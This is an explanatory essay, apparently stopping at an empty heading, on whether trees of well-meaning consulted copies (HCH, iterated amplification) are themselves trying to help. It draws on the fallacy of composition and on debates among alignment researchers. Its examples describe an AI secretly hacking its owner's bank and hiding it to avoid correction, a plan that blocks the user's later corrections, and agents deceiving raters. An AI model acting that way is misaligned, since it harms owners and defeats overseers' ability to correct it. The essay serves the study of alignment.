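# Does a system built from helpful parts try to help? Composition in trees of consulted copies

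## The consultation tree and the inference from its members

"Humans consulting HCH" (HCH) is a hypothetical arrangement in which a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed it as part of a programme for supervising AI systems on questions too large for any one person to answer or check. The copies form a tree. The copy at the top, called the root, receives a question from a user outside the tree and gives the final answer. The copies it consults form the next level, the copies they consult form the level below that, and so on down to a last level whose members answer unaided.

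Even if every copy in the tree is trying to help, it does not follow that the tree as a whole is trying to help. Christiano and his best-known critic agree on this, but they disagree about what one would have to add to make the conclusion follow. The question now bears on working systems too. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that AI agents with individual alignment training can still act in misaligned ways as a group.

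### HCH as a recursion

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, first posted in January 2016, Christiano (2018) imagines a man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and later a critic of the scheme, suggested giving it a recursive acronym, HCH. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes described HCH as one model of a good answer: what a person would say if they had thought for longer and had more resources.

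Write H(q, M) for the answer that the person H gives to question q while able to consult M. HCH is then an M that satisfies

M(q) = H(q, M) for every question q.

This equation can have many solutions. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, no copy ever does any work, and any set of answers whatever satisfies it. Christiano accepted in the comments under his post that HCH has no unique definition, even for a fixed person, unless the chains of questions come to an end. A tree with a bottom level avoids the difficulty:

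HCH₀(q) = H's answer to q without help

HCHₙ₊₁(q) = H(q, HCHₙ)

In the simplest version, a question goes down the tree when one copy consults another, and the answer comes back up. Copies on separate branches never talk to each other, so, as one commenter noted, a tree working on a mathematical conjecture might prove the same lemma thousands of times.

Such trees grow quickly. Another commenter asked Christiano what a tree could do with ten levels, ten questions per copy and one day of thinking each, which comes to about 1.1 billion copies and three million years of work. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies could also pass around pointers to material, but said that most people were less optimistic. The commenter was less optimistic too, arguing that a person can't become fluent even in calculus in the one day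 each copy gets.

### A question about a bridge

For example, a user asks whether her town should close an old bridge. The root splits this into two questions, "is it unsafe?" and "could traffic cope without it?", and puts each to a separate copy. The first might ask further copies what the last inspection found and how heavy the trucks are. The second might ask others how many vehicles cross on a weekday and how long the detour is. The root then advises closing the bridge if both answers are yes, and keeping it open otherwise.

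The tree's composition rule is how the copies split questions and combine the answers. Even this small rule includes a value judgment, because it keeps an unsafe bridge open when traffic could not do without it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, discuss a similar case, the choice between two designs for a public transit system. A person could ask separately about usefulness, cost and possible risks, but would still have to decide how to weigh the benefits and which risks to accept.

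Each copy also has an asker, the person or copy that gave it its question. The user is the root's asker, and the root is the asker of the copy working on traffic. That copy may never learn who the user is or that her question was about closing anything.

### One round of amplification and distillation

Nobody can run a billion copies of a person, so the practical proposals train a model to approximate the tree. Amplification makes an agent more capable by letting it consult many copies of itself. Distillation trains one fast model to imitate the amplified system. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as the procedure in which a human H answers a question with access to a model M, and imitative amplification as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M). For the bridge, one round works as follows.

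1. H receives the user's question, Q.
2. H writes a first subquestion, Q₁ ("is it unsafe?"), and a copy of the current model X returns a subanswer, A₁ = X(Q₁).
3. H writes Q₂ ("could traffic cope without it?") and receives A₂ = X(Q₂). H may go on in this way up to some fixed number of subquestions.
4. H reads the subanswers and gives a final answer, A.
5. Training adjusts X so that, given Q alone, it predicts A.

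The new X then replaces the old one, and the next round begins. Ajeya Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, labels the successive models A[0], A[1] and so on. A[0] imitates the person working alone, A[1] imitates the person with several copies of A[0] to consult, and A[2] imitates the person with several copies of A[1]. If everyone asks two subquestions, A[1] stands in for three people, A[2] for seven and A[10] for 2,047. With perfect imitation, A[n] would give the same answers as HCHₙ. Real imitation is imperfect, and Christiano and colleagues expect the trained model to reach its answers quite differently from the tree. Distillation can therefore fail separately from amplification. The inference from the copies to the tree concerns only amplification, so it would be in question even if distillation were flawless.

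Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A hand-written program stood in for the human and split the questions. The models learned these tasks almost as quickly as models trained directly on the correct answers. This is good evidence that the recursion can work as a training method. It doesn't bear on whether a tree of people would be trying to help, because each task had a correct answer that a computer could check, and none required working out what a user wanted.

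According to the same paper, amplification has no external measure of success, and "the objective is implicit in the way that the human coordinates the copies". Any objective a tree has must therefore come from its members and its composition rule.

### What it takes for one copy to be trying to help

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He has since called this property intent alignment, for example in an interview on AXRP. He gives the example of an assistant who goes to the shop to buy apples because it believes H likes them, when H actually prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it is trying to do what H wants, even though it is mistaken about what that is. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading of "what H wants". On the *de re* reading, the assistant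 would not be aligned, because the particular thing it is trying to do, buy apples, is not something H really wants.

Christiano chose the *de dicto* reading so that alignment would depend on an assistant's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An aligned assistant can misread an instruction, overlook a bad side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Teaching it more about H makes it a better assistant without making it more aligned. An aligned assistant is still motivated to find things out, so it should decide whether to ask about oranges by weighing how much the choice matters against how annoying the question would be.

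Suppose the copy working on traffic in the bridge tree thinks the user is worried about commuters, when she is worried about ambulances. It is still trying to help when it gives her a careful answer about rush hour.

Christiano describes his definition as "extremely imprecise". He finds both "trying" and "what H wants" unclear when applied to machines, and he rejects inferring a system's motive from the objective that shaped it. Evolution, for example, optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that people have an incentive to maximize their fitness. Motive is harder still to identify in a tree, which has no single mind in which to look for one.

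### The inference and its appeal

With that definition in hand, the inference has one premise:

*Premise:* every copy in the tree is trying to help.

*Conclusion:* the tree as a whole is trying to help the user.

The inference is appealing because it would apply to trees of any depth. A single well-meaning person is a tree of depth 0. If a well-meaning person consults several trees of depth n that are all trying to help, the result is a tree of depth n + 1 whose parts are all trying to help, so by the inference the new tree is trying to help too. Repeating this step from depth 0 reaches every depth. Trying to help would then be an inductive invariant, a property that holds at the first level and that each added level preserves.

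People who want to supervise very capable systems have good reason to hope that good intentions pass from each level of the tree to the next. They build the tree to answer questions that no person can answer, so no person can check its intentions by marking its answers. If good intentions did pass upward, they would only need to check them at the bottom, where the questions are small and the member is an ordinary person.

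Cotra's summary comes close to inferring that the whole system is aligned because its members are. Cotra writes that every copy of A[0] acts just as a human assistant would in each individual decision, and so "we can hope" that the amplified system preserves alignment. But the summary later lists the preservation of alignment by amplification among the properties the scheme needs to work, which treats it as still to be established. The comparison with human organizations makes the inference more appealing. Christiano and colleagues point out that each copy is trained only to solve the problem it receives, so nobody has to manage office politics or conflicting preferences. This would remove one familiar way for an organization to go wrong, its members' private aims, but the inference holds only if there is no other way.

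### Neither side defends it

In a critique of Christiano's approach, Yudkowsky used the term "straw assertion" for the claim that an aggregate of aligned parts is aligned. He thought the conclusion obviously needed some assumption beyond the alignment of the parts, and he expected Christiano to agree. He compared this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows rules that produce Chinese replies. Christiano answered that his argument had never been that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned".

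Christiano put it more bluntly in the comments on Wei Dai's post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018). Dai could not see how an aligned person might train an unaligned AI through a misunderstanding, when the same person might do the same unaligned things if left to work for long enough. Christiano replied that "A giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned." He did not think amplification would automatically preserve alignment. He hoped to show by induction that it could, but granted that the argument "isn't trivial". He thought a single aligned person who carries out a long enough computation can produce an unaligned result for the same reason.

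Dai then summarized the position by saying that alignment alone does not survive amplification, but alignment plus some unknown X might. Christiano agreed that one could strengthen the property in this way, and added that one could instead change the structure of amplification. Yudkowsky had similarly asked for a narrower assumption that is true, and wrote that he did not know which one Christiano had in mind. Christiano expects that some workable version of X exists, while Yudkowsky doubts that small agents with little time can supply it.

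### A test for an aim of the whole

Calling a tree aligned or unaligned requires a way to tell what it is trying to do. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers one that does not require looking inside a mind. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so blocking the water is not its aim.

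Their smallest worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If the experimenter reverses the odds, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has a chance to learn of the change starts choosing left. This switch is the evidence that the mouse was after the cheese to begin with.

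As a working test, we can say that a tree has a certain aim if its outputs keep changing to suit that aim when circumstances change. To apply the test, we keep the user's question the same and vary the circumstances. In one version the inspection finds deep cracks, in another a new bridge has just opened downstream, and in a third the user mentions that she runs the ambulance service. A tree that is trying to help her will change its advice, or the reasons and warnings that go with it, to suit each version. If a tree advises closing the bridge every time, its advice may be right today only by coincidence.

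For the test to work, the change has to reach the tree, as it had to reach the mouse. If no copy is told about the new bridge, unchanged advice is not evidence about the tree's aim. One change is also seldom enough, because most single adjustments are consistent with several aims. Suppose the user plainly hopes to keep the bridge. While the inspection reports are good, a tree that tries to help her and a tree that tries to please her give the same advice. Their advice differs only when a bad report comes in.

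Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on where its boundary is drawn. Kenton and colleagues observe that a thermostat would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, though its designers would have built it differently had they known. On their account, the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. Similarly, if a tree has a fixed composition rule that would change only if its designer rewrote it, the adaptation belongs to the tree and the designer together, not to the tree alone.

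### Three ways to fall short

When a tree of well-meaning copies gives the user bad advice, the test separates three possibilities.

The tree may have no stable aim. Its advice on the bridge might depend on which subanswer the root happened to read last, and worse inspection reports might make it more likely to recommend closure in some cases and less likely in others. In that case the tree is not trying to do anything, so it is not trying to help.

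The tree may have an aim other than helping. Its advice might move reliably, and even cleverly, towards whatever the user will be glad to hear across many variations, even if no copy chose this or knows about it. Christiano worries about this more than about disorder. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he traced misalignment to specific optimization pressures inside a system and said the goal of amplification was to gain capability without adding such pressures.

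The tree may also try to help and fail. For example, it might advise keeping a dangerous bridge open because the only inspection report it can find is a favorable one from ten years ago, before the bridge became dangerous. If it had this year's report, it would correct its advice. This is the apples-and-oranges case for a whole tree. The inference concludes that the tree is trying to help, which is still true when the help fails. Only a tree with no stable aim, or with an aim other than helping, would be a counterexample.

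Christiano and Dai debated where to draw the line between failed help and incorrigibility. In Christiano's broad sense, a corrigible system is disposed to keep its operator informed, in control and able to correct it. Dai imagined an AI whose owner asks it to make some money, and which undetectably hacks into the owner's bank because it does not know that the owner would think this wrong. Christiano classed the hack as a failure of competence. He said the AI would count as incorrigible if it had hidden the hack because discovery would have led to correction. The hack and the damage are the same in both versions, but the test distinguishes them because in the second version the AI would stop hiding the hack if discovery no longer led to correction.

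Dai replied that a system that often made mistakes of this kind is not what most people mean by aligned AI. This is a fair point about harm, since a driver on the bridge is in equal danger whether the tree had the wrong aim or an old report. But the remedies differ. A newer report fixes the problem if the tree was trying to help, whereas a tree with another aim would use it to pursue that aim.

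## When a property of the parts carries over to the whole

The inference from the copies to the tree belongs to a family of arguments, studied by logicians since Aristotle, which conclude that a whole has a property because all its parts have it. If every part of a statue is copper, the statue is copper, but a crane made entirely of light parts can still weigh many tons. Logicians call the bad cases the fallacy of composition, and the reverse mistake, from a whole to its parts, the fallacy of division. *Debts, Oligarchies, and Holisms* (Finocchiaro, 2013) starts from the neutral term "argument from composition", which covers both good and bad cases, to avoid calling good arguments fallacies.

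When a property of the parts doesn't carry over to the whole, it can matter a great deal. Gough and Daniel (2009) discuss one example, the paradox of thrift, in *The Fallacy of Composition*. A household that spends less and saves more becomes richer. If every household does this at once, shops sell less, their employees and suppliers earn less, and the country may end up saving less than before. Each household is trying to become richer in a sensible way, but together they may make the country poorer.

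### Aristotle's cases

Aristotle discussed composition in two works. ICAR's *Composition and Division*, an entry in a dictionary of argumentation, collects his examples. In the *Sophistical Refutations*, he treats composition as a confusion of language. "Five is two and three" is true if "two and three" stays together, but absurd if the sentence is split into "five is two" and "five is three". Similarly, a person who can carry a table and can carry a cupboard may not be able to carry both at once.

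In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle applies the idea to actions. Orestes killed his mother, Clytemnestra, because she had killed his father. It is right that a woman who kills her husband should die, and that a son should avenge his father. Orestes did both in one act, but Aristotle suggests that the two may not make a right act when combined. Gough and Daniel connect the modern fallacy of composition with the *Rhetoric*, where the mistake lies in an assumption that the listener supplies.

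Orestes' defense is close to what happens in a consultation tree. In the bridge example, one copy may judge correctly that the bridge is unsafe, and another that traffic could cope without it. Neither has judged whether the town should close the bridge. That takes a further judgment, which could be wrong even if the first two are right.

### Each copy, or the copies together

The inference is appealing partly because of the word "all". A statement about a group is distributive if it is true of each member separately, and collective if it is true only of the members together. Gough and Daniel use the example of the Sutter brothers, a Canadian hockey family, who are "both numerous and talented". Each brother is talented, but they are numerous only as a group.

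Mixing up the two readings leads to mistakes. A bus uses more fuel than a car, but it does not follow that buses use more fuel in total than cars. If a bus uses ten times as much fuel as a car, and a city has a hundred cars for every bus, its cars together use ten times as much as its buses.

"The copies are trying to help the user" can mean that each copy is trying to help her (the distributive reading) or that they are trying to help her jointly, as six people carry a piano that none of them could lift alone. The inference moves from the first reading to the second, and anyone who doesn't separate the two may not notice that this step needs justification.

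Replacing "all" with "each" removes the ambiguity but does not justify the step from parts to whole. In *Duets, Cartoons, and Tragedies*, the philosopher Govier accepts that words such as "remember" and "forgive" often change meaning between a person and a nation, but denies that this explains the whole problem, because one must still ask what evidence about individuals could support a claim about the group. Finocchiaro (2014), in *Ubiquity, Ambiguity, And Metarationality*, likewise separates the confusion over "all" from two other kinds of reasoning that are also called the fallacy of composition, one from the parts of an object to the object and the other from the members of a group to the group.

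### Preservation under a composition rule

Some properties carry over from all the parts to the whole. Fallacy Files' *Composition* calls them "expansive", a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Visibility is expansive because anything with visible parts is itself visible, but invisibility is not, since a visible human body is made of cells too small to see. Finocchiaro gives the example of mass, which a machine has if all its parts do. The argument from parts to whole is valid by definition for an expansive property, but the definition does not help to identify which properties are expansive.

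It also leaves out how the parts go together, which in a tree is the job of the composition rule. A more exact definition includes the rule. A composition rule R preserves a property P if, whenever all the inputs to R have P, the result has P. In symbols, for all inputs x₁, …, xₙ:

if P(x₁) and … and P(xₙ), then P(R(x₁, …, xₙ)).

One rule may preserve a property that another does not. For example, the product of two odd numbers is odd, as in 3 × 5 = 15, but their sum is even, as in 3 + 5 = 8. So we can't say whether oddness carries over without specifying the operation.

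In the consultation tree, the inputs are a person H and the trees of depth n that H consults, and the result is a tree of depth n + 1. The inputs have to be people and trees, not their answers, because a written answer is not trying to do anything. If H working alone is trying to help and the rule preserves this property, the property is an inductive invariant and holds at every depth. But the premise that every copy is trying to help does not settle whether the rule preserves the property. A single case in which the inputs have the property and the result lacks it would show that the rule does not.

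### Two questions to ask of a property

The argumentation theorists van Eemeren and Grootendorst, in *The fallacies of composition and division*, propose two questions for telling which properties carry over.

- Is the property absolute or relative? Color and material are absolute, because one can establish them without comparing the thing to anything else. Size, weight and price are relative to a standard, and the standard changes with the kind of thing. A big mouse is not a big animal.
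- Does the property depend on how the parts fit together? Green peas make a green heap however they lie. Edible ingredients make an edible meal only if the cook combines them properly.

On their account, a property carries over only if it is absolute and does not depend on structure.

| | Does not depend on structure | Depends on structure |
|---|---|---|
| **Absolute** | white, iron, wooden: carries over | round, edible, poisonous: does not |
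| **Relative** | heavy, small, big: does not | good, strong, poor: does not |

They give examples of each kind of failure. An agricultural machine made only of aluminum parts is not light, although each part is light for a part. Sodium and chlorine are poisonous, but their compound is table salt. Four triangles can form a triangle or a rectangle. A team of world-class soccer players may not be a world-class team, because the standards for a team are different and the players have to suit one another. Their closest example to a consultation tree is a government cabinet, which may be irresolute even when every minister is resolute, because the ministers want different things.

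"Is trying to help" fails on both counts. It is relative because trying to help means trying to help someone. The copy working on traffic would be helping its asker, while the tree would be helping the user. "Light" is relative to a standard of comparison rather than to a person, but the problem is the same, because the same words set one condition for the part and another for the whole. Writing "is trying to help the user" in both places would avoid this, but the premise would then be much harder to satisfy, since most of the copies have not been told about her.

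Whether a tree is trying to help also depends on its structure. Suppose the bridge has deep cracks, and the tree asks three copies instead of one whether the bridge is safe. Each copy honestly does its best and has an independent 70 percent chance of noticing the cracks. A fixed procedure then passes one of the three replies to the root. Even with the same copies and the same intentions, the chance that the root receives a warning about the cracks depends on this procedure. The chance is 70 percent if the procedure selects a reply at random, 97 percent if it selects the most alarming reply, and 34 percent if it selects the most reassuring one.

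The tree with the reassuring procedure gives the same advice even if two of its three copies have already found the cracks. "Trying to help and failing" therefore describes it less well than it describes a tree that has only an old inspection report. If the test is whether advice adapts to circumstances, the tree with the reassuring procedure is a weaker candidate for trying to help than the other two, although its copies mean just as well.

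The two questions are useful, but they do not settle every case. Ritola (2009), in *Commentary on Gough & Daniel*, points out that softness is relative, yet a mattress with only soft parts is very probably soft. In *Ubiquity, Ambiguity, And Metarationality*, Finocchiaro takes the two conditions to be necessary at best, and not sufficient. A simple case supports this. If two boxes hold exactly ten screws each, together they hold twenty. "Holds exactly ten screws" is absolute and does not depend on how the boxes are stacked, but it does not carry over. So the failure of "is trying to help" on both counts is a good reason to distrust the inference, but it does not prove that a tree of well-meaning copies never tries to help.

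### Whether there is a single mistake

Philosophers disagree about whether all the bad cases involve the same error. Gough and Daniel quote William Rowe, who concluded in 1962 that "we can have no formal or general characterisation" of the fallacy. An argument with the same form as a fallacious one is good when it is about a brown chair or a metal desk.

Govier holds that the fallacy is real, and that people who reason from parts to whole without considering differences of structure reason badly even if their conclusion is true. Her example is a cookie whose visible parts are all brown. The cookie is brown, but she says that anyone who infers this from the parts alone is right only by luck. Ritola disagrees that this is luck, because a person who understands color has good reason to think that it carries over. He seems right about the cookie, but understanding what it is to try to help gives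 no comparable reason to think that trying to help carries over from the copies to the tree.

Govier also argues that the fallacy involves more than generalizing from too few cases. Supporters of South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission told stories of individuals who had forgiven each other, and went on to speak of national reconciliation. She argues that more stories would not have justified that conclusion, because reconciliation between groups requires something to happen between the groups. Similarly, an auditor of a tree could check any number of copies and find them all well-meaning without learning how their answers combine.

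Govier says that the fallacy of composition can appear in deductions, analogies, generalizations and inferences to the best explanation. Finocchiaro uses this against her. He replies that a fallacy is traditionally defined as a common kind of argument that seems correct but is not, and that mistakes found in so many kinds of argument do not form a separate kind. He thinks the usual mistake is to oversimplify when moving from the small scale to the large.

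This dispute makes little difference to the tree. Rowe, Govier and Finocchiaro all accept that facts about the parts support some conclusions about wholes well and others poorly, and none of them thinks we can tell which from an argument's form alone. John Searle's Chinese Room argument, which moves from a man who does not understand Chinese to a system that does not, also needs more than its form. Any such argument depends on the kind of support its premise gives.

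### What the premise about the copies can support

Without further premises, the inference is invalid. The triangles show that an argument of this form can have a true premise and a false conclusion. Some arguments of this form are still valid because of what their words mean, as with mass, but the meaning of "trying to help" doesn't make this one valid. There is no contradiction in a tree where every copy means well but a fixed procedure discards every warning before it reaches the root.

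People often leave premises unstated, however, and a charitable reader supplies them. Gough and Daniel suggest the premise that whatever holds for a thing's parts holds for the thing itself. As a general rule this is false. Ritola thinks it is also more than the arguer needs, since someone who infers that a desk is metal is making a claim about metal and not about every property of desks. For the tree, a premise of the narrower kind that he recommends would be:

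*If every copy in the tree is trying to help, the tree as a whole is trying to help.*

With this premise the argument is valid. The philosopher Edwards observes that such linking premises do not have to be necessary truths. A valid deduction can also use an empirical truth. But the new premise is the disputed step, so anyone who adds it needs separate grounds for believing it. We know that a whole made of metal parts is metal because we know what it is for a thing to be metal. Grounds for the premise about trees would have to come from facts about the composition rule. Yudkowsky was asking Christiano for an assumption of this sort when he asked for something narrower and true.

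The inference might instead be a rough prediction. Ritola looks at hockey rosters before the season starts and expects teams with above-average players to finish above average, though he knows from experience that he can be wrong. Well-meaning copies could likewise be evidence of a well-meaning tree, and they are surely better evidence than ill-meaning ones. But Ritola has many seasons of rosters and results to compare, and nobody has a comparable record for deep consultation trees. Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that individually trained agents can be misaligned as a group, which is a reason for caution.

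A prediction also gets weaker as it is repeated. Suppose that good intentions pass from one level of the tree to the next with a probability of 0.95. The probability that they pass through ten levels in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and for fifty levels it is about 0.08. A valid deduction could be repeated fifty times with no loss. Inductive support therefore cannot provide a guarantee for trees of every depth, which is what made the inference attractive. Even a fairly high probability for deep trees would require the risk of failure at each level to shrink as the tree grows.

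One can also argue by analogy that a tree tries to help, since it is in some ways like one person thinking for longer, and a well-meaning person who thinks for longer is still trying to help. Govier judges such analogies by whether the individual and the group differ in ways that matter to the conclusion. In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, the character Philo objects on similar grounds to the argument that the universe must have a designer because some of its parts do, asking whether watching a hair grow could teach us anything about how a man comes into being. One person thinking for longer can connect a late thought with an early one, while copies on separate branches never talk to each other. The analogy is a reason to examine how a tree works, but it cannot replace that examination.

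### When groups do have aims

Govier thinks we can attribute aims and attitudes to an organized group when some members deliberate together, they represent the others, and the others know what they decided and do not object. For example, the executive of a political group discusses letters that have gone missing and decides to stop using the national mail. This shows that the executive distrusts the postal service. If the members hear of the decision and accept it, the group distrusts the postal service too.

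The simplest consultation tree does not meet these conditions. Copies on separate branches do not deliberate together. The root resembles the other copies because all are copies of one person, but they have not authorized it to act for them. The copy that worked on traffic never learns what advice the user received, so its silence cannot count as consent. Govier's account therefore gives no reason to attribute the copies' good intentions to the tree. The tree might still have the aim of helping for another reason, such as the way its advice adapts.

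### Helpful wholes without helpful parts

The inference from well-meaning copies to a well-meaning tree is invalid, but that isn't evidence that its conclusion is false. A particular tree of such copies may well be trying to help.

A helpful whole also does not require helpful parts. Gough and Daniel note that singers of average ability can make an excellent choir. *Ubiquity, Ambiguity, And Metarationality* includes a political example, Robert Michels's argument that political parties inevitably become oligarchies and that a democratic society must therefore become one too. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected that a democratic society allows competition between its parties, which a party does not allow within itself. Even if every party were an oligarchy, competition between them could keep the society from becoming one.

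The composition rule can do something similar for a tree. Suppose three copies again report on the bridge, and one lies about the cracks because it wants to keep the bridge open no matter what. If the procedure passes on whatever at least two copies report, and both honest copies notice the cracks, the root still receives a report of them and can warn the user.

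## Helping the asker and helping the user

If we assume only that every copy is trying to help, a copy deep in the tree could be trying to help either the asker or the user.

Christiano has given more than one answer to the question of whom a copy tries to help. At the start of *Universality and security amplification*, he expects copies of himself to make an honest effort to help the group reach its goal. A little later he defines corrigible behavior as cooperating with "the person on the other end of the conversation", which includes being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions. In a tree, that person is the asker, but the conclusion of the inference is about the user.

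### The order of the quantifiers

Write T(c, p) for "copy c is trying to help p". The weakest reading of the premise is:

(1) ∀c ∃p T(c, p): for every copy, there is someone whom it is trying to help.

A stronger reading reverses the two quantifiers:

(2) ∃p ∀c T(c, p): there is someone whom every copy is trying to help.

(2) implies (1), but (1) can be true without (2). For example, every child has a mother, but no woman is the mother of every child. Logicians call the mistaken step from (1) to (2) a quantifier shift. The mistake is easy to miss in English because "every copy is trying to help someone" can mean either (1) or (2).

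A tree with two copies shows the difference. The user asks the root a question, and the root asks copy A. The root is trying to help the user. A, who has never heard of her, is trying to help the root. So (1) is true, but (2) is false because there is no one whom both copies are trying to help. Each copy is trying to help its own asker, but that doesn't make (2) true, because the asker changes from copy to copy.

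A copy can try to help the user without knowing who she is, much as a mail carrier tries to get a letter to a stranger. On Christiano's *de dicto* reading, its aim could be to help "whoever this tree is working for". But the copy also needs some way to act on this aim. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano notes that if an assistant cannot recognize or communicate with a person, it may not be meaningful to ask whether it is aligned with them. A copy that knows only the question "what does a loaded gravel truck weigh?" is close to this case. It would give the same answer whatever the user wanted, so its answer is no evidence that it is trying to help her in particular.

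### Helping is not transitive

Suppose A is trying to help the root, and the root is trying to help the user. If helping were transitive, it would follow that A is trying to help the user too. "Taller than" is transitive, because if Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carl, Ann is taller than Carl, but "parent of" is not, because my parent's parent is not my parent. If helping were transitive and each copy in the tree were trying to help its asker, every copy would be trying to help the user.

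But trying to help is not transitive, because it depends on what the helper has in mind. Suppose a student in a locksmith's evening class uses the lessons to help a friend get into someone else's apartment. The locksmith was trying to help the student, and the student was trying to help the friend, but the locksmith was not trying to help the friend and would have refused if the friend had asked.

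Even if we ignore motives, an answer that helps the root doesn't necessarily help the user. A's answer can be exactly what the root wanted and still be of no use to the user.

### A one-sided text about the bridge

The bridge example shows how this can happen when every copy acts in good faith.

1. The user asks whether the town should close the bridge.
2. The root asks copy A, "what is the case for closing it?", meaning to find out how good that case is.
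3. A takes this as a request for an argument, and asks copy B to write the strongest case for closing the bridge.
4. B writes a page about the cracks, the cost of repairs and a bridge that collapsed elsewhere. B leaves out the engineers' opinion that the cracks are superficial, because A did not ask for the other side.
5. A sends the page to the root.
6. The root reads it as the result of a balanced inquiry and advises the user to close the bridge.

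B gave A what A wanted, A gave the root what A thought the root wanted, and the root gave the user what looked like the best evidence. Every copy tried to help its asker, but the user got misleading advice.

Some invented numbers show how far the root can go wrong. Suppose the root initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the bridge should close. It assumes that a balanced inquiry would produce such a damning page 90 percent of the time if the bridge should close, and 10 percent of the time if it shouldn't. After reading the page, the root is 90 percent confident that the bridge should close. But B was writing as an advocate, and would have produced a page like this 95 percent of the time if the bridge should close, and 85 percent of the time if it shouldn't. The page therefore supports only about 53 percent confidence, which is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85). The root could have worked this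 out if it had seen A's instruction to B.

Every copy was trying to help its asker, even though A didn't tell the root that the page was one-sided. One could object that A was therefore not fully cooperative, since Christiano's definition includes volunteering useful information. But A believed that the root had asked for an argument, and lawyers don't usually label their briefs "one-sided". A was mistaken about what the root knew and wanted, which on Christiano's account is a failure of knowledge, not motive.

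If this happens once, the tree has tried to help and failed. It is more serious if some copy always requests the strongest case for whatever the question proposes and the root always treats the reply as balanced. Such a tree will recommend closing the bridge if the user asks whether to close it, and keeping it open if she asks whether to keep it open. A new inspection report will not change this. Users who phrase their questions around what they hope to do will usually be told to do it, although no copy is trying to please them. If a helpful copy is one that helps its asker, this tree is a counterexample to the inference.

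One simple remedy is for the tree to also request the strongest case against each proposal. Another is to attach to every answer the question that produced it. Both change the composition rule but not the copies' intentions.

### Values without the person who holds them

In the bridge example, a misunderstanding caused the harm. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* gives another example, in which nobody misunderstands a question. A copy deciding what to do for the user asks "What does the user want?" and receives a description of her values, V. It then asks another copy "What behavior is best according to those values?" Christiano says that these innocuous-looking steps would produce incorrigible behavior by accident.

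Suppose V is "safe crossings at low cost". The copy that answers the second question might conclude that the town should demolish the bridge this week. This removes the danger for good, costs less than years of inspections, and stops any later council from reopening the bridge. Preventing reopening is an advantage by the standard of V, but the user may well see it as a serious drawback if she wants the town to be able to reverse the decision and did not think to mention it. The copy has correctly answered a question about a list of values, without trying to override her.

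The question leaves out the wish to stay correctable because V is fixed. Suppose the user's real values, V′, are slightly different from V. If she can correct the plan, she will move it toward V′, which usually makes it worse by the standard of V. The best plan according to V therefore prevents her corrections, or is complete before she can make any. Christiano (2017) argues more generally in *Corrigibility* that if an agent accepts correction only as a means to values it shares with its overseer, a slight divergence in those values is enough to make them adversaries. This would be the usual case, since any written description of a person's values is likely to be slightly wrong.

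Christiano would replace the question with "Given that V is my best guess about the user's values, what should I do?" One sensible response is to check the guess. Suppose the copy thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the user cares most about commuters and a 20 percent chance that she cares most about ambulances. A detour designed for commuters is worth 10 to her if the guess is right and −50 if it is wrong. Asking her first leads to a plan worth 10 in either case, minus 1 for asking.

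- If the copy looks for the best behavior according to "she cares most about commuters", it compares 10 for the detour with 10 − 1 = 9 for asking first, and does not ask.
- If it treats this as a guess, the detour is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2 on average. Asking first is still worth 9, so it asks.

Dai was puzzled by the example because he had assumed that any sensible description of the user's values would include uncertainty about them. Christiano answered that uncertainty is not enough. The copy also has to keep in mind that V is supposed to be this particular user's values, which is why her reactions are evidence about V. If it finds itself planning to prevent her from stopping it, it should notice that this is bad. Another commenter asked whether the original question would be safe with a good enough model of the user and only mild optimization. Christiano thought it would never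 be robustly corrigible.

Everyone in this example means well, including the copy that split the question, but Christiano concludes that this copy, besides being sensible, must know which kinds of optimization make a system incorrigible. He thought a paranoid person alive today might conceivably manage this, but he was mainly counting on progress in the theory. William Saunders (2018) agrees in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that splitting tasks in a corrigible way requires understanding AI safety concepts.

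*"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) rejects iterated amplification as a route to very powerful AI but keeps a related idea of Christiano's. An agent that tries to get a high rating from a person has a reason to deceive her. If the agent instead chooses plans she would approve of now, a plan to deceive her scores badly, because she does not want to be deceived. The essay compares the second kind of agent to a man who is proud of his honesty. He would love his mentor's approval but won't use a trick to get it, because he can imagine what the mentor would think of the trick.

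A copy could similarly imagine the user and ask whether she would approve of a demolition that prevents the town from changing its mind. The question then involves a person again, but only an imagined one. A reader objected in the comments that no feedback would correct the imagined approval if it diverged from what is good. This is a particular problem for a copy deep in the tree, which cannot ask the real user.

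### Dai's argument from translation

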